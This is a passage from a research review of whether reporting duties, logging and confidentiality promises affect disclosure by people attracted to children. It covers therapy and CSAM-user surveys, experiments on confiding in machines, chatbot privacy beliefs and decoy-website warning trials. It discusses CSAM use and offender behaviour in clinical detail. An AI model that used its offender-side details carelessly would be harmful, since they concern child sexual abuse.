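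AI companies could run a better version of the Maryland study. A company that changes its rules could count, before and after the change, how often users disclose an attraction or a fear of offending. It could also compare users who saw a clear notice with similar users who had not yet received one. Publishing only totals would protect individual users. The company would need to count disclosures the same way throughout, because a new classifier could change the count even if users were disclosing just as often.

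## What people attracted to children say about disclosure

The Maryland figures show that patients stopped disclosing abuse, but not why. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed people attracted to children about what kept them from telling a therapist, doctor or helpline. Respondents often cite fear of being reported, but how it ranks against shame, cost or seeing no need for help depends heavily on whom the researchers asked.

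### Therapy clients who told and clients who kept quiet

Jahnke, Blagden and colleagues (2023), in *Secret-keeping in therapy by clients who are sexually attracted to children*, tested whether clients' beliefs about reporting laws are linked to not telling a therapist about the attraction. In early 2021 they recruited 346 participants on English- and German-language web forums for people attracted to children. The comparison included the 136 who were at least as attracted to children as to adults, had been in therapy without a court order, and had passed checks for honest and serious answers. Of these, 96 had told their last therapist about the attraction and 40 had not.

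Participants rated how sure they were that the law in their country had required mental health professionals to report suspected child sexual abuse at the time, from 1 ("Yes, surely") to 5 ("No, surely not"). Clients who had disclosed averaged 2.23, and those who had not averaged 1.87. Clients who had not disclosed were slightly surer that a duty existed, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.225).

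This is weak evidence that reporting laws make no difference. Both averages are close to "yes", so the sample probably had too few clients who believed there was no duty for a good comparison. It was also smaller than the 158 the researchers had planned for, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The question was about suspected *abuse*, and a client might be certain that such a law exists and equally certain that it does not cover an attraction he has never acted on. Jahnke and colleagues suggest that knowing the law well may calm a client's fears.

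Many participants who had kept quiet mentioned the risk of a report when they explained their decision in their own words. One, who had looked at CSAM in the past, called the risk "way too high" and cited stories others had posted online. Another wrote that even a trusting therapist might have to put something in the notes for insurance. This participant feared the record itself, and that fear would apply equally to a stored chat. Only two participants mentioned that a therapist had reported them, although the researchers did not ask everyone about this directly.

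The groups differed most clearly in how they rated their relationship with the therapist. Clients who had disclosed their attraction rated it 67 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 among those who had not. Those who disclosed may have done so because they trusted the therapist, or they may have come to trust the therapist because the disclosure went well. They were also older and more strongly attracted to children relative to adults, so they may have had more reason to raise the subject. Many said they disclosed in desperation, when they could no longer cope alone.

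German figures suggest that people often stay silent for reasons other than reporting laws. Jahnke and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 40 clients of a German prevention project who had been in therapy before. Although German therapists are bound by strict secrecy rules, 19 of the clients (48%) had not told an earlier therapist about the attraction, compared with 29% in the forum sample. The comparison is rough, since people may turn to a specialist project because they could not be open in ordinary therapy. Some may also not have known how well German law protected them.

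Research on other secrets helps to explain why fear and shame are hard to separate here. In one study that Jahnke and colleagues review, three out of four clients who withheld a secret from their therapist did so out of shame or embarrassment. In another, clients who hid suicidal thoughts mainly feared practical consequences, such as being sent to hospital. Attraction to children is a sexual secret that can also have serious consequences outside therapy, so people who hide it probably have both motives.

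### Whether telling a therapist helped

Participants also rated, from memory, how well they had been functioning before and after therapy, again on a scale of 100 points.

| Client group | People in the group | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and felt supported | 64 | 32 points |
| Did not disclose | 40 | 23 points |
| Disclosed and did not feel supported | 25 | 7 points |

Clients who disclosed to an unsupportive therapist reported less improvement than clients who never disclosed. One participant described a therapist who turned cold, lectured them and ended the therapy. Clients who disclosed to a supportive therapist reported more improvement than those who never disclosed, but this difference is less certain because it was statistically significant in one test and fell just short in another.

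These ratings cannot prove that the therapist's reaction caused the difference. Some participants were recalling therapy from years earlier, and a person whose therapy failed may remember the therapist as colder than the therapist was. But the pattern casts doubt on the assumption that candour always brings better help. According to Jahnke and colleagues, an earlier survey by Levenson and Grady (2019) found that people attracted to children value the same qualities in a professional as other clients do, such as warmth and empathy.

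### How fear of a report ranks

Chronos and colleagues list the barriers to treatment that each study in their review identified, without ranking them. Of the 16 community studies with an entry, seven include fear of being reported, nine include stigma, rejection or another hostile reaction, and three include cost. These counts are only a rough guide to importance, because many of the studies were small sets of interviews, and a barrier is listed regardless of how many participants raised it.

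Two surveys that report counts give very different rankings. *Factors Associated with Help-Seeking Among Online Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders* (Insoll, Soloveva and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who use child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Its main survey appeared when people searched for terms associated with CSAM on search engines for the dark web, a part of the internet reached through anonymising software. Between May 2021 and November 2023, 4,493 people who answered in English or Spanish said they used CSAM.

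Of those who answered the relevant questions, 55% wanted to stop, but only 13.8% had ever sought help. Another 27.2% chose the answer "I am afraid to seek help", which does not specify what they were afraid of. Fewer than a quarter of those who had sought help said they received any.

A second survey by the same researchers, with 255 respondents who were all visitors to the anonymous Finnish self-help programme ReDirection, asked about specific obstacles to seeking help. Of the 218 who answered the question, 104 said that something had previously hindered them from seeking help, and 103 specified what it was.

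The other ranking comes from *Formal help-seeking among community-based Czech individuals with sexual interest in minors* (Martinec Nováková, Krejčová and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used commercial survey panels, whose members answer questionnaires on many subjects, and found 97 adults who said the idea of sexual contact with a child under 15 aroused them. Twelve had sought professional or other formal help about their sexual interests. The other 85 gave their reasons for not seeking it.

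Respondents in both surveys could choose several answers. A dash means the researchers did not offer that answer. The figures out of 104 come from a separate question for ReDirection users who had struggled to find a suitable service.

| Reason or obstacle | ReDirection users | Czech panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being caught or reported | 82 of 103 | 5 of 85 |
| Fear of stigma | 78 of 103 | – |
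| Fear of rejection or a bad reaction from a professional | 52 of 103 | 5 of 85 |
| Difficulty admitting the need for help | 41 of 103 | – |
| No need for help | – | 63 of 85 |
| Confidence in their own self-control | – | 15 of 85 |
| No anonymous service to be found | 73 of 104 | – |
| No information on the right help | 57 of 104 | 2 of 85 |
| Cost (for ReDirection users, also waiting times and similar problems) | 42 of 104 | 2 of 85 |

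Fear of being caught was the most common obstacle among the ReDirection users, chosen by 82 people, or 38% of those who answered the question about obstacles. Fear of stigma was close behind, with 78 people, and most of those who chose either fear must have chosen both. More than half of those who answered said that nothing had hindered them.

Fear of being reported hardly comes up in the Czech survey. The most likely explanation is that this fear becomes an obstacle only once someone wants help. The ReDirection users had all sought help, whereas three quarters of the Czech respondents who had not sought it saw no need to. Even so, a third of those who saw no need rated at least one problem, such as anxiety or depression, as urgent.

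The two groups also had different things to fear. ReDirection is for people who use CSAM or are at risk of using it, and most of its users have presumably committed a crime that the police could investigate. The Czech researchers selected people based on what aroused them, whether or not they had done anything illegal. This fits the pattern in the clinic data, where reporting duties seemed mainly to deter the people they covered.

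### What callers told the evaluators of Stop It Now

*Call to keep children safe from sexual abuse* (Brown, Jago and colleagues, 2014) evaluated the Stop It Now helpline in Britain through interviews, focus groups and a questionnaire. Participants said the confidentiality policy was essential to making contact and then speaking openly. They accepted its limits, but recognised that rules on passing on information are a critical barrier for people who have not yet offended or whose offences nobody has discovered.

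Participants who had offended gave four main reasons for not calling sooner, which Brown and colleagues do not rank. They had denied or played down what they were doing, felt ashamed, believed there was nowhere to turn, or feared the consequences of disclosure. Some had visited their family doctor intending to disclose but said nothing because they feared the legal and personal consequences.

Most of the interviewees who were worried about their own behaviour had called only after their arrest. By then they had much less to lose by talking, so people whom nobody suspects may not share their approval of the confidentiality limits. In 2012–13, 48% of the helpline's callers had committed a sexual offence, while 8% were people who might pose a risk but had not offended.

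A shortage of staff was also a large barrier. In the year to March 2014, the helpline answered about 520 calls a month and missed about 2,200. Some missed calls must have been repeated attempts by the same people, but Brown and colleagues warn that other callers may have given up, in which case the confidentiality policy was irrelevant to them.

### Fear can also lead people to seek help

Fear of the police can also lead people to seek help. When Insoll and colleagues asked ReDirection users why they had sought help, 54% said they feared being caught or knew that what they did was illegal, and 69% cited guilt or shame. The same emotions can therefore keep one person silent and push another towards treatment, or do both to the same person at different times.

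Posts on a dark-web forum are similarly mixed. In *Self-reported desistance and help-seeking approaches of child sexual offenders on the darknet*, Cahill, Cubitt and colleagues (2025) of the Australian Institute of Criminology analysed 715 posts from 2012 to 2022, which they selected from discussions about changing behaviour or getting help. One user compared seeing a therapist about the attraction to "playing Russian roulette". Others had been in therapy and praised it, and many saw psychological treatment as a source of support.

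Users who considered therapy often planned to hide the attraction or their offences from the therapist, as one would expect if reporting duties make people less candid. A therapist could therefore spend months treating someone without learning that a child was being harmed.

Cahill and colleagues found that the forum users' most common strategy for avoiding sexual contact with children was to view CSAM instead, and that users seldom expressed concern about the harm to children. The researchers concluded that users probably wanted to change mainly because of difficulties in their lives and fear of detection. Some might therefore have had less reason to stop if they had felt entirely safe from the police.

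In the dark-web survey, 31.6% of respondents who sought contact with children online every week after viewing CSAM had looked for help to stop, compared with 10.1% of those who had never sought such contact. Some of the people who pose the greatest danger are therefore among the most likely to ask for help, which makes the consequences of both reporting them and scaring them off more serious.

### Whether professionals would report attraction alone

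The fear of being reported is more reasonable if professionals do report people who have done nothing. For *Primary Health Professionals' Beliefs, Experiences, and Willingness to Treat Minor-Attracted Persons*, Lievesley, Swaby and colleagues (2022) surveyed 220 health professionals, over 90% of them in Britain. The sample included family doctors, who are often the first professionals people attracted to children approach, as well as nurses, psychologists and counsellors. It excluded specialists in this field.

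Most of the professionals had never had a patient disclose a sexual attraction to children. When the researchers asked whether they would report a patient to another agency because of such an attraction, 103 of roughly 140 (nearly three quarters) said yes, although attraction alone is not normally a ground for breaking confidentiality.

Professionals who had actually heard at least one such disclosure were more restrained, and 26 of the 77 (34%) had reported a patient. The researchers did not establish why, so some of these patients may have admitted an offence or had access to a child. The proportion of *patients* reported may also be well below a third, because half of the 77 had heard two or more disclosures, and a professional who had reported only one patient still counted among the 26.

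The gap between 74% and 34% has several possible explanations. Meeting a patient may make the attraction seem less alarming. Patients may avoid telling professionals who seem hostile. The experienced group also contained more mental health workers, who held less stigmatising views than the general medical staff. "Another agency" could mean a child-protection team as well as the police.

An earlier Canadian study led by Stephens, which Lievesley and colleagues and Jahnke and colleagues both cite, had similar findings. It gave mental health professionals descriptions of patients and asked what they would do. Those with more stigmatising attitudes were more likely to say they would make a child-protection report, even where the circumstances did not call for one. The patient's use of CSAM or access to children also influenced their decisions.

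A person who tells a randomly chosen British family doctor about an attraction to children therefore takes a real risk, even if the law protects him. The risk is probably much smaller with a therapist who specialises in the subject. One of Jahnke and colleagues' participants interviewed a therapist before the first session and was confident that the therapist would not make an inappropriate report. Other people in the studies that Chronos and colleagues reviewed asked for a transparent reporting protocol or an assurance of anonymity.

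### The argument over forum samples

Most of this research relies on members of online communities for people attracted to children. These members may be unusually distressed or unusually interested in therapy. They also read one another's accounts of betrayal by therapists, so a few bad experiences can frighten many people. A survey on such a forum therefore partly measures the opinions that circulate there.

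The review by Chronos and colleagues suggests that the choice of sample can greatly affect reported interest in treatment. In one online sample, 68.3% were interested in treatment. In the only general-population study they found, the German survey of 8,718 men, 13.9% of the men with a sexual interest in children were interested in treatment. The two studies defined sexual interest in children differently, but the gap is very wide.

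Farmer, Salter and Woodlock make a more fundamental criticism of the literature in their review of how academics use the term "minor-attracted person". They object that researchers have adopted a label promoted by communities of people attracted to children, along with some of those communities' assumptions, such as a heavy emphasis on stigma. Other researchers have responded to this criticism. The dispute is partly about language, which has little bearing on whether reporting rules keep people from disclosing their attraction, and partly about whom researchers study and how far to believe what those people say.

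The critics' objection to the sampling is strong. Respondents' wishes are also not a neutral guide to prevention. In a study of 50 women attracted to children, the things respondents said would make it easier to seek help included anonymity and supportive therapists, but also the legalisation of sexual contact with children. Someone may sincerely want confidential therapy and also hold beliefs that make abuse more likely.

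The main defence of forum samples, which Jahnke and colleagues make in their own paper, is that they let researchers study people outside prisons and court-ordered treatment, whom prevention has to reach. Forum members are also more likely than the general public to have had to decide whether to tell a professional, so researchers can learn about that decision from their answers, even if they can't use them to estimate how common it is.

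Survey panels avoid the influence of forum culture but have other weaknesses. The agency that ran the Czech survey could contact its members by email and rewarded them for taking part, which may have made some doubt its promise of anonymity. Those most afraid of exposure could deny the interest at the first question, and the researchers would then never have asked them about fear. Others may have qualified without thinking of themselves as attracted to children; one respondent, for example, explained that there was no need to seek help for bisexuality.

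A 2023 survey led by Salter and cited by Cahill and colleagues falls between these extremes. Of the Australian men who reported sexual feelings towards people under 18, 29.6% were concerned about those feelings and wanted information and support. This large minority might benefit from a service they trusted, though the other 70% would probably not be looking for one.

### Reasons people give and what they do

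Even in a perfect sample, people would not always know or admit why they kept quiet. Fear of being reported is an easier reason to give than shame or not wanting to stop, and it places the blame on someone else. Among people who have offended, denial can be mistaken for caution. Several of Brown and colleagues' participants admitted that they had not thought their behaviour was harmful or illegal until the police arrested them.

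The opposite error is also possible. A person who fears exposure so much that he never considers therapy may tick "I don't need help". The Czech researchers would then count him among the 63 who saw no need, although a believable promise of secrecy might have changed his mind.

Jahnke and colleagues' study is valuable because it compares a stated reason for not disclosing with whether people had told their therapist. The stated fear was common, but the related belief did not predict disclosure. Among ReDirection users, fear of the law and fear of stigma were about equally common. Together, these findings make it unlikely that reporting rules are the main reason most people who have only an attraction to disclose stay silent. The evidence that such rules matter is stronger for people who have used CSAM or abused a child.

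### Chatbots

None of these researchers asked participants about general-purpose chatbots. Much of the fieldwork took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chronos and colleagues do not mention chatbots in their list of barriers. Any conclusions about chatbots are therefore inferred from how people feel about therapists, doctors and helplines.

The closest evidence, from the helpline evaluation, concerns a different group. Some people who were worried about another person's behaviour, or about a child, had hesitated to look for help online because they feared that someone would flag their search terms. A parent who suspects a relative might hesitate to ask a chatbot for the same reason. Surveys of people attracted to children would not capture this hesitation.

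A chatbot removes several of the obstacles in the table. It costs little or nothing, has no waiting list and is easy to find, and the user does not have to see a therapist's reaction. But the company still has a record of the conversation and may report it, so fear of a report could account for a larger share of the remaining nondisclosure than it does in therapy. A chatbot can also reject users, for example by refusing to continue or lecturing them. Jahnke and colleagues' results suggest that some users who are rejected would have been better off not disclosing.

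A useful survey would recruit through general panels as well as prevention services, and include separate questions on disclosing an attraction, disclosing past use of CSAM and disclosing a present danger to a child. It would also cover what people had typed into a chatbot, what they had left out, and whether they had told anyone else since.

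## Experiments and surveys on confiding in machines

The researchers who surveyed people attracted to children did not ask about chatbots, but psychologists have studied how other people confide in machines. Their experiments offer evidence on whether people tell a machine more than they would tell a person, and whether they hold back again once they believe somebody is watching.

### A listener in the next room

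A 1996 meta-analysis found that people disclosed more on computer forms than by traditional methods, especially about anything illegal, unethical or stigmatised. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer*, tested one possible reason, that people relax when they think nobody is listening.

For this experiment, published in 2014, the researchers recruited 239 adults through the classified-ads site Craigslist. An animated figure on a screen interviewed each participant about their health. It asked about matters such as sleep, nodded at the answers and offered phrases like "I'm sorry to hear that". The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interview, and told the others that a colleague in another room was operating the figure and could see and hear them. In both groups, a person operated the figure in some interviews and software did in the rest,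 so the researchers could separate the effect of what participants believed from the effect of what actually operated the figure.

Participants who believed the interviewer was automated were less afraid of being judged, with an average score of 16.5 against 18.6, and tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether a person actually operated the interviewer made no detectable difference to either score. One participant who had heard about the colleague complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

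The effect was modest. Gratch and colleagues give the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but their averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person who believed a colleague was watching would be more fearful than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time. The analysis also covered only 154 of the 239 participants, partly because the researchers dropped people who had not believed the story, which could have made the two groups less comparable. The questionnaires measured how people felt rather than what they revealed, but *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, a later paper by the same team (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017), reports that people who thought the interviewer was automated also disclosed more personal details.

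This comes close to testing human review at an AI company, because the conversation was the same for everyone and only their belief about whether a person had access to it differed. But the colleague was supposedly watching live, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI would read a flagged chat later, if at all, which probably inhibits people less. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which people seal written answers in an envelope. They answer more honestly than they would aloud, even though they know someone will eventually open it.

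The experiment also measured only the discomfort of having an audience. At-risk users may be most afraid of a visit from the police, but the researchers promised anonymity to both groups, and no participant had any reason to expect one.

### When answers go on the record

Studies of soldiers come closer to a situation where candour has consequences. American service members returning from deployment fill in an official health questionnaire that goes into their military records, and many fear it could harm their careers. Lucas and colleagues cite a study in which soldiers who answered the same questions anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms. Only some of the soldiers took the anonymous version, and they may have differed from the rest, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

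Lucas and colleagues then added an animated interviewer. They asked 24 National Guard members three questions about post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) on the official form, on an anonymised computer form and in conversation with the interviewer. Participants reported the most symptoms to the interviewer. In a second, larger sample, the difference between the interviewer and the anonymised form fell just short of statistical significance. In the first study, the interview always came after the anonymised form and its questions were worded slightly differently, so part of the difference could come from being asked twice. If the effect is real, a friendly manner can lead people to disclose things they leave off an anonymous form. General-purpose chatbots are also friendly, but conversations with them are not anonymous.

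A British experiment separated the effect of giving a name from the effect of having one's answers recorded. For *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (2012), Fear, Seddon and colleagues gave questionnaires to 611 military personnel in Iraq, with every second person receiving an anonymous version. The other version asked for a name, date of birth, service number and address. The researchers assured everyone that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care.

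Of those who answered anonymously, 4.8% reported symptoms of probable PTSD, compared with 1.7% of those who gave their names. For common mental disorders such as depression and anxiety, the figures were 22.9% and 18.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The PTSD result is based on only 15 people in the anonymous group and 5 in the named group, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Still, it suggests that even a strict promise of confidentiality, which is much more than AI companies offer their users, does not fully replace anonymity.

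### Experiments with chatbots

Experiments with chatbots do not show that people reliably tell machines more than they tell other people. *Digital Confessions* (2024) describes an experiment in which 286 people talked to either a chatbot or a human and rated how intimate their disclosures had been. The ratings did not differ between the two groups. People feared judgement less from the chatbot but trusted the human more, and these two effects may have cancelled each other out.

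Feeling anonymous was the only direct predictor of more intimate disclosure. This fits the idea that logging matters, but the researchers controlled whether people were assigned to a chatbot or a human, not how anonymous they felt. People who had just confided a lot might have decided afterwards that they must have felt anonymous.

One small study found the opposite of the usual claim that people disclose more to machines. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 people talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a research assistant named Sam. People wrote more to Sam, although most suspected that Sam was also a chatbot. The questions covered neutral subjects such as work, health and personal goals, where people have little to fear from a human listener, so it would be a mistake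 to expect the same result for a confession.

The experiment closest to a company's retention rules varied what a chatbot said about its memory. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 Americans chat with a bot on two consecutive days. The bot told half of them that it was a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation, and told the rest that it was a companion that would remember everything and get to know them. It asked about loneliness and lost relationships on one day and hobbies on the other.

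Most of the comparisons showed no difference. The promise to forget did not significantly change how honest people said they had been or how much they wrote. It made people more comfortable only when they answered the emotional questions on the first day (5.9 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale). People who answered the questions about hobbies first were equally comfortable with either bot on the second day. With so many comparisons, one or two positive results could easily arise by chance.

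If the result holds up, a promise to forget helps most when someone confides in an unfamiliar system straight away. A person who has used the same assistant for months may already feel comfortable enough without one. The researchers logged every message, including those to the bot that said it would forget, although they did not read them. OpenAI may similarly keep ChatGPT's temporary chats for a while.

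People may also tell a chatbot more than they would on reflection. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, participants tended to overshare in a chatbot interview on a sensitive topic. When they could revise the transcript afterwards with help from AI, they left in fewer identifying details, and the interviews were still just as useful to the researchers. That arrangement would be almost ideal for someone who has only an attraction to discuss, but if a child is in danger, the authorities would need the identifying details.

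Outside the laboratory, *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts about mental health, found that some people avoided direct disclosures because they worried that developers could read their conversations. Forum posts can't show how common this is.

### What a promise of confidentiality achieves

The best-known randomised test of confidentiality promises is *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997). Ford and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 pupils at three Californian high schools. The doctor promised unconditional confidentiality in one version, promised confidentiality with exceptions in another, and did not mention confidentiality in the third.

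Of the pupils who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to tell the doctor sensitive things about sex, drugs or their mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The promise therefore made the difference for about one pupil in 13. Its effect on whether they would go back to the doctor was larger:

| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Pupils willing to return |
|---|---|
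| Nothing | 53% |
| A promise with exceptions | 62% |
| An unconditional promise | 72% |

The promise with exceptions, the only kind that most therapists and any AI company could honestly make, had about half the effect of the unconditional one. This is encouraging for services that explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, since pupils who heard about the exceptions were still more willing to return than those who heard nothing. But more than half of the pupils would have withheld sensitive information even after a promise. They were also responding to an imagined visit and might have acted differently at a real one.

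*A Matter of Trust*, a later review of confidentiality in the treatment of young people, likewise finds that even brief conversations about it seem to make adolescents more willing to disclose. In one study it cites, most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider. They mainly fear that the doctor will tell their parents. Teenagers worried about their own attraction to younger children share this fear and have several worse ones.

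Promises of confidentiality can also backfire. Singer, Hippler and Schwarz found in *Confidentiality Assurances in Surveys* (1992) that an elaborate assurance could make people less willing to take part in a survey, apparently because they expected more threatening questions. Singer and two other colleagues later reviewed the experiments on such assurances and found that they modestly improved responses when the questions were sensitive. A chatbot that opened every conversation with a page of privacy terms could therefore alarm people with ordinary requests, while a short notice shown when someone raises a sexual attraction to children would more likely reassure that person, provided that its content was reassuring.

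### After the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency. The documents revealed surveillance that had been going on for years, so researchers could study what happens when people learn about monitoring that already exists.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30% after the leaks, depending on the calculation, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Traffic to the comparison groups of articles did not change in the same way.

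The main difficulty is knowing what the traffic would have been without the Snowden leaks. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 sent people to articles about terrorism shortly before the leaks, so some fall was likely anyway. Wars and attacks elsewhere also change this traffic. The data left out views on mobile phones, which more and more readers were using, although that should have affected the comparison articles as well. A different choice of articles or start date might have produced a smaller effect.

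*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) compares Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners before and after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about government surveillance. Independent raters judged how likely each search term was to get someone into trouble with the American government, and how personally sensitive it was. After the leaks, people searched less for the terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government. In the United States the drop was mostly limited to these terms, but in other countries searches for personally sensitive terms fell too.

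This design is stronger in one respect. The ratings came from people with no stake in the result, and a general loss of interest in Google would have affected all the terms. But Google publishes only relative search volumes, so the researchers could not tell whether a few people had stopped searching or many had become slightly more careful. Some users may also have switched to another search engine and kept looking for the same information.

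Neither study involved confiding in anyone. Reading about the Taliban is lawful and not especially shameful, and few of these readers can have been in real danger of investigation. If publicity made some of them more cautious, it could plausibly do the same to people who could lose their family or freedom if their secret came out.

### What chatbot users believe

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who regularly used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. They left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment material to avoid attracting people who were already worried about it. Participants often underestimated or misunderstood the risks in how companies handled their data.

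Some participants wrongly thought that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protected their chats. The law binds organisations such as hospitals, doctors and health insurers, not a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public. Participants tended to confuse the chatbot's empathetic style with the accountability of a human therapist. They also worried less about emotional disclosures than about their financial details or location.

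Even if HIPAA did apply to chatbots, it would give an at-risk user less protection than he might think, because it allows doctors and hospitals to report child abuse to the authorities.

A larger study, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, found similar gaps. It asked whether people knew six facts, including that employees can review chats and that courts and the police can subpoena them. Only 25% knew about subpoenas, and 43% knew none of the six facts. Among active AI users, a third knew none. DuckDuckGo promotes its chatbot service as private, so it benefits from results like these, and its statement about subpoenas is imprecise, since OpenAI normally requires a warrant for the contents of conversations. But the questions were simple, and the results agree with the interviews.

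In the same survey, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as a close friend, a parent or a doctor. People who confide in this way probably include some with a secret attraction to children, though the survey had no question about what the secrets were.

People who don't know the details do not necessarily trust the companies. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and that respondents on average doubted their own would stay private. Nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT anyway, more than a third had discussed their finances, and 12.7% had asked for legal guidance. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center reported similar ambivalence in *Mixed comfort levels sharing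 personal health information with chatbots*. Among Americans who use chatbots for health questions, 29% were very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information, 42% were somewhat comfortable and 26% were not.

These findings are compatible if most people suspect that someone could see what they write but don't imagine a particular person reading it or what would happen next. Such a general suspicion is easy to set aside late at night, when no one else is available to talk to. People may also weigh the risk correctly and accept it, since very little would happen to most of them if a stranger read their questions about cholesterol, for example.

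*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, found that participants who knew a lot about companies' data practices were not consistently more worried or more cautious than the rest. Several of these participants did choose Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's privacy promises at the time. How much privacy that choice gives them depends on the current policy, which can change, as Anthropic's retention policy did in 2025.

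Tran and colleagues also tested which facts about data sharing matter to users. Each participant rated 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT history, with details that varied at random. People objected less if they had given consent, if the data were anonymous or if someone had removed the personal details. Whether the recipient was a hospital, a technology company or a government agency made no detectable difference. That is reasonable for people with nothing to fear from the government, but someone who has viewed CSAM would very probably care a great deal whether a hospital or a police force read their history.

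### Rules that users do not know

If most users do not know that staff may read flagged chats, a company's reporting rule currently deters fewer people from disclosing than its wording might suggest. This weakens the second of the five claims the chilling argument depends on, that users have some belief about the rule.

The same ignorance also puts people at risk. A man who believes that health privacy law covers his chatbot may describe his fantasies in detail or admit to an old offence. The company may then keep the conversation, and the police may later obtain it. If he had known the rules, he might have gone to an anonymous helpline or a lawyer first. Such ignorance sometimes helps protect children, because an abuser who does not know that anyone is reading may reveal a child who needs rescuing. But when a man has harmed nobody, it puts him at risk without benefiting any child.

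Overestimating how much a chatbot company reports also does harm. A user who wrongly assumes that any mention of attraction to children goes straight to the police will say nothing. This belief deters disclosure as a strict reporting rule would, even though the company has no such rule. Surveys have not measured how common the belief is among users in general or among people attracted to children.

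Publicity can quickly change how aware people are of chatbot privacy. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 2.5 million posts on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, which found that awareness of privacy rose after security incidents and after the release of features with doubtful effects on privacy. In August 2025, researchers discovered that ChatGPT conversations users had shared by accident were searchable on Google, and some contained passport numbers and medical records. If a company sent the police to a man who had only asked for help, and the case was widely reported, more people could learn about reporting from it than have from any privacy policy. The story would probably spread fastest on the forums where people attracted to children already exchange accounts of therapists who reported them.

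A company therefore can't rely on ignorance of its rules to keep users candid. A single news story could end that candour, and users who lost trust might not believe a better policy afterwards.

### From ordinary users to people who risk arrest

Most participants in these studies risked little by confiding. They were American adults paid a few dollars for an online task, pupils imagining a visit to the doctor, or soldiers worried about their careers. None of the experiments selected people who had committed a serious crime or feared they would.

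There are good reasons to expect larger effects among at-risk users. The advantage of computers over human interviewers was greatest for illegal and stigmatised behaviour, and a desire for sexual contact with children is among the most stigmatised. The consequences of disclosure also seem to matter more than the audience. An imagined observer in the next room had a modest effect, whereas soldiers reported only a quarter to a half as many symptoms on a form that went into their records as on an anonymous one. These studies measured different things, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared precisely, but a possible report to the police is much more like the form that went into soldiers' records than like the imagined observer.

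Other differences could make the effects smaller. Some at-risk users are too afraid to disclose anything under any policy. Others are desperate enough to tell the truth whatever the rules are, as many therapy clients did when they could no longer cope alone. A promise of confidentiality can change the behaviour only of people between these extremes, and nobody knows how many there are.

The relevance of these experiments also depends on what is being disclosed. For someone who discloses only an attraction, the main danger is being found out, so the experiments on embarrassment and anonymity are fairly relevant. Someone who has viewed CSAM also risks prosecution, which no ordinary experiment recreates. A company also couldn't honestly give that person the unconditional promise of confidentiality that did most to bring Ford's pupils back.

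Researchers would find it hard to run a direct test. If they promised secrecy to people who might be abusing a child, they could learn about a victim and be unable to help without breaking that promise. If they warned participants that they might have to report them, those with the most to reveal would be the first to drop out. Field trials of warnings and offers of anonymous help avoid part of this problem, because researchers can count what people do without asking them to confess.

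## What people do when warned or offered anonymous help

People who search for CSAM reveal an interest in it, so researchers can show them a warning or a link to anonymous help and count how they respond. Such counts used to be rare. According to the University of the Sunshine Coast's *How pop up warnings and chatbots could disrupt online child sex abusers*, a review of more than 1,100 publications found only six that described digital interventions in use. Two much larger field studies, on Google Search and the dark web, appeared in 2026.

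### Decoy websites

Jeremy Prichard of the University of Tasmania led three randomised experiments that used decoy pornography websites. In at least two of them, visitors came from a fake men's fitness site called GetFit, where the researchers placed an advertisement for the decoy among real ones. When a visitor clicked the advertisement, software sent him either straight to the decoy's landing page or to a warning first. The researchers then recorded whether he tried to enter the decoy site.

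The researchers could not offer CSAM, for legal and ethical reasons. In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) used "barely legal" pornography as a stand-in, because it is lawful but eroticises sex between adults and minors. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) reused the 2021 design and added messages that encouraged people to get help.

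| Trial | Visitors | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, "barely legal" site | 419 | 73% | About 50% (police tracing or illegality); up to 62% across all four warnings |
| 2022, image-sharing site | 528 | 60% | 43% (text on illegality); 38% (same text with a cartoon arrest) |
| 2024, "barely legal" site | 474 | About 75% | 35% to 47% (deterrent or therapeutic) |

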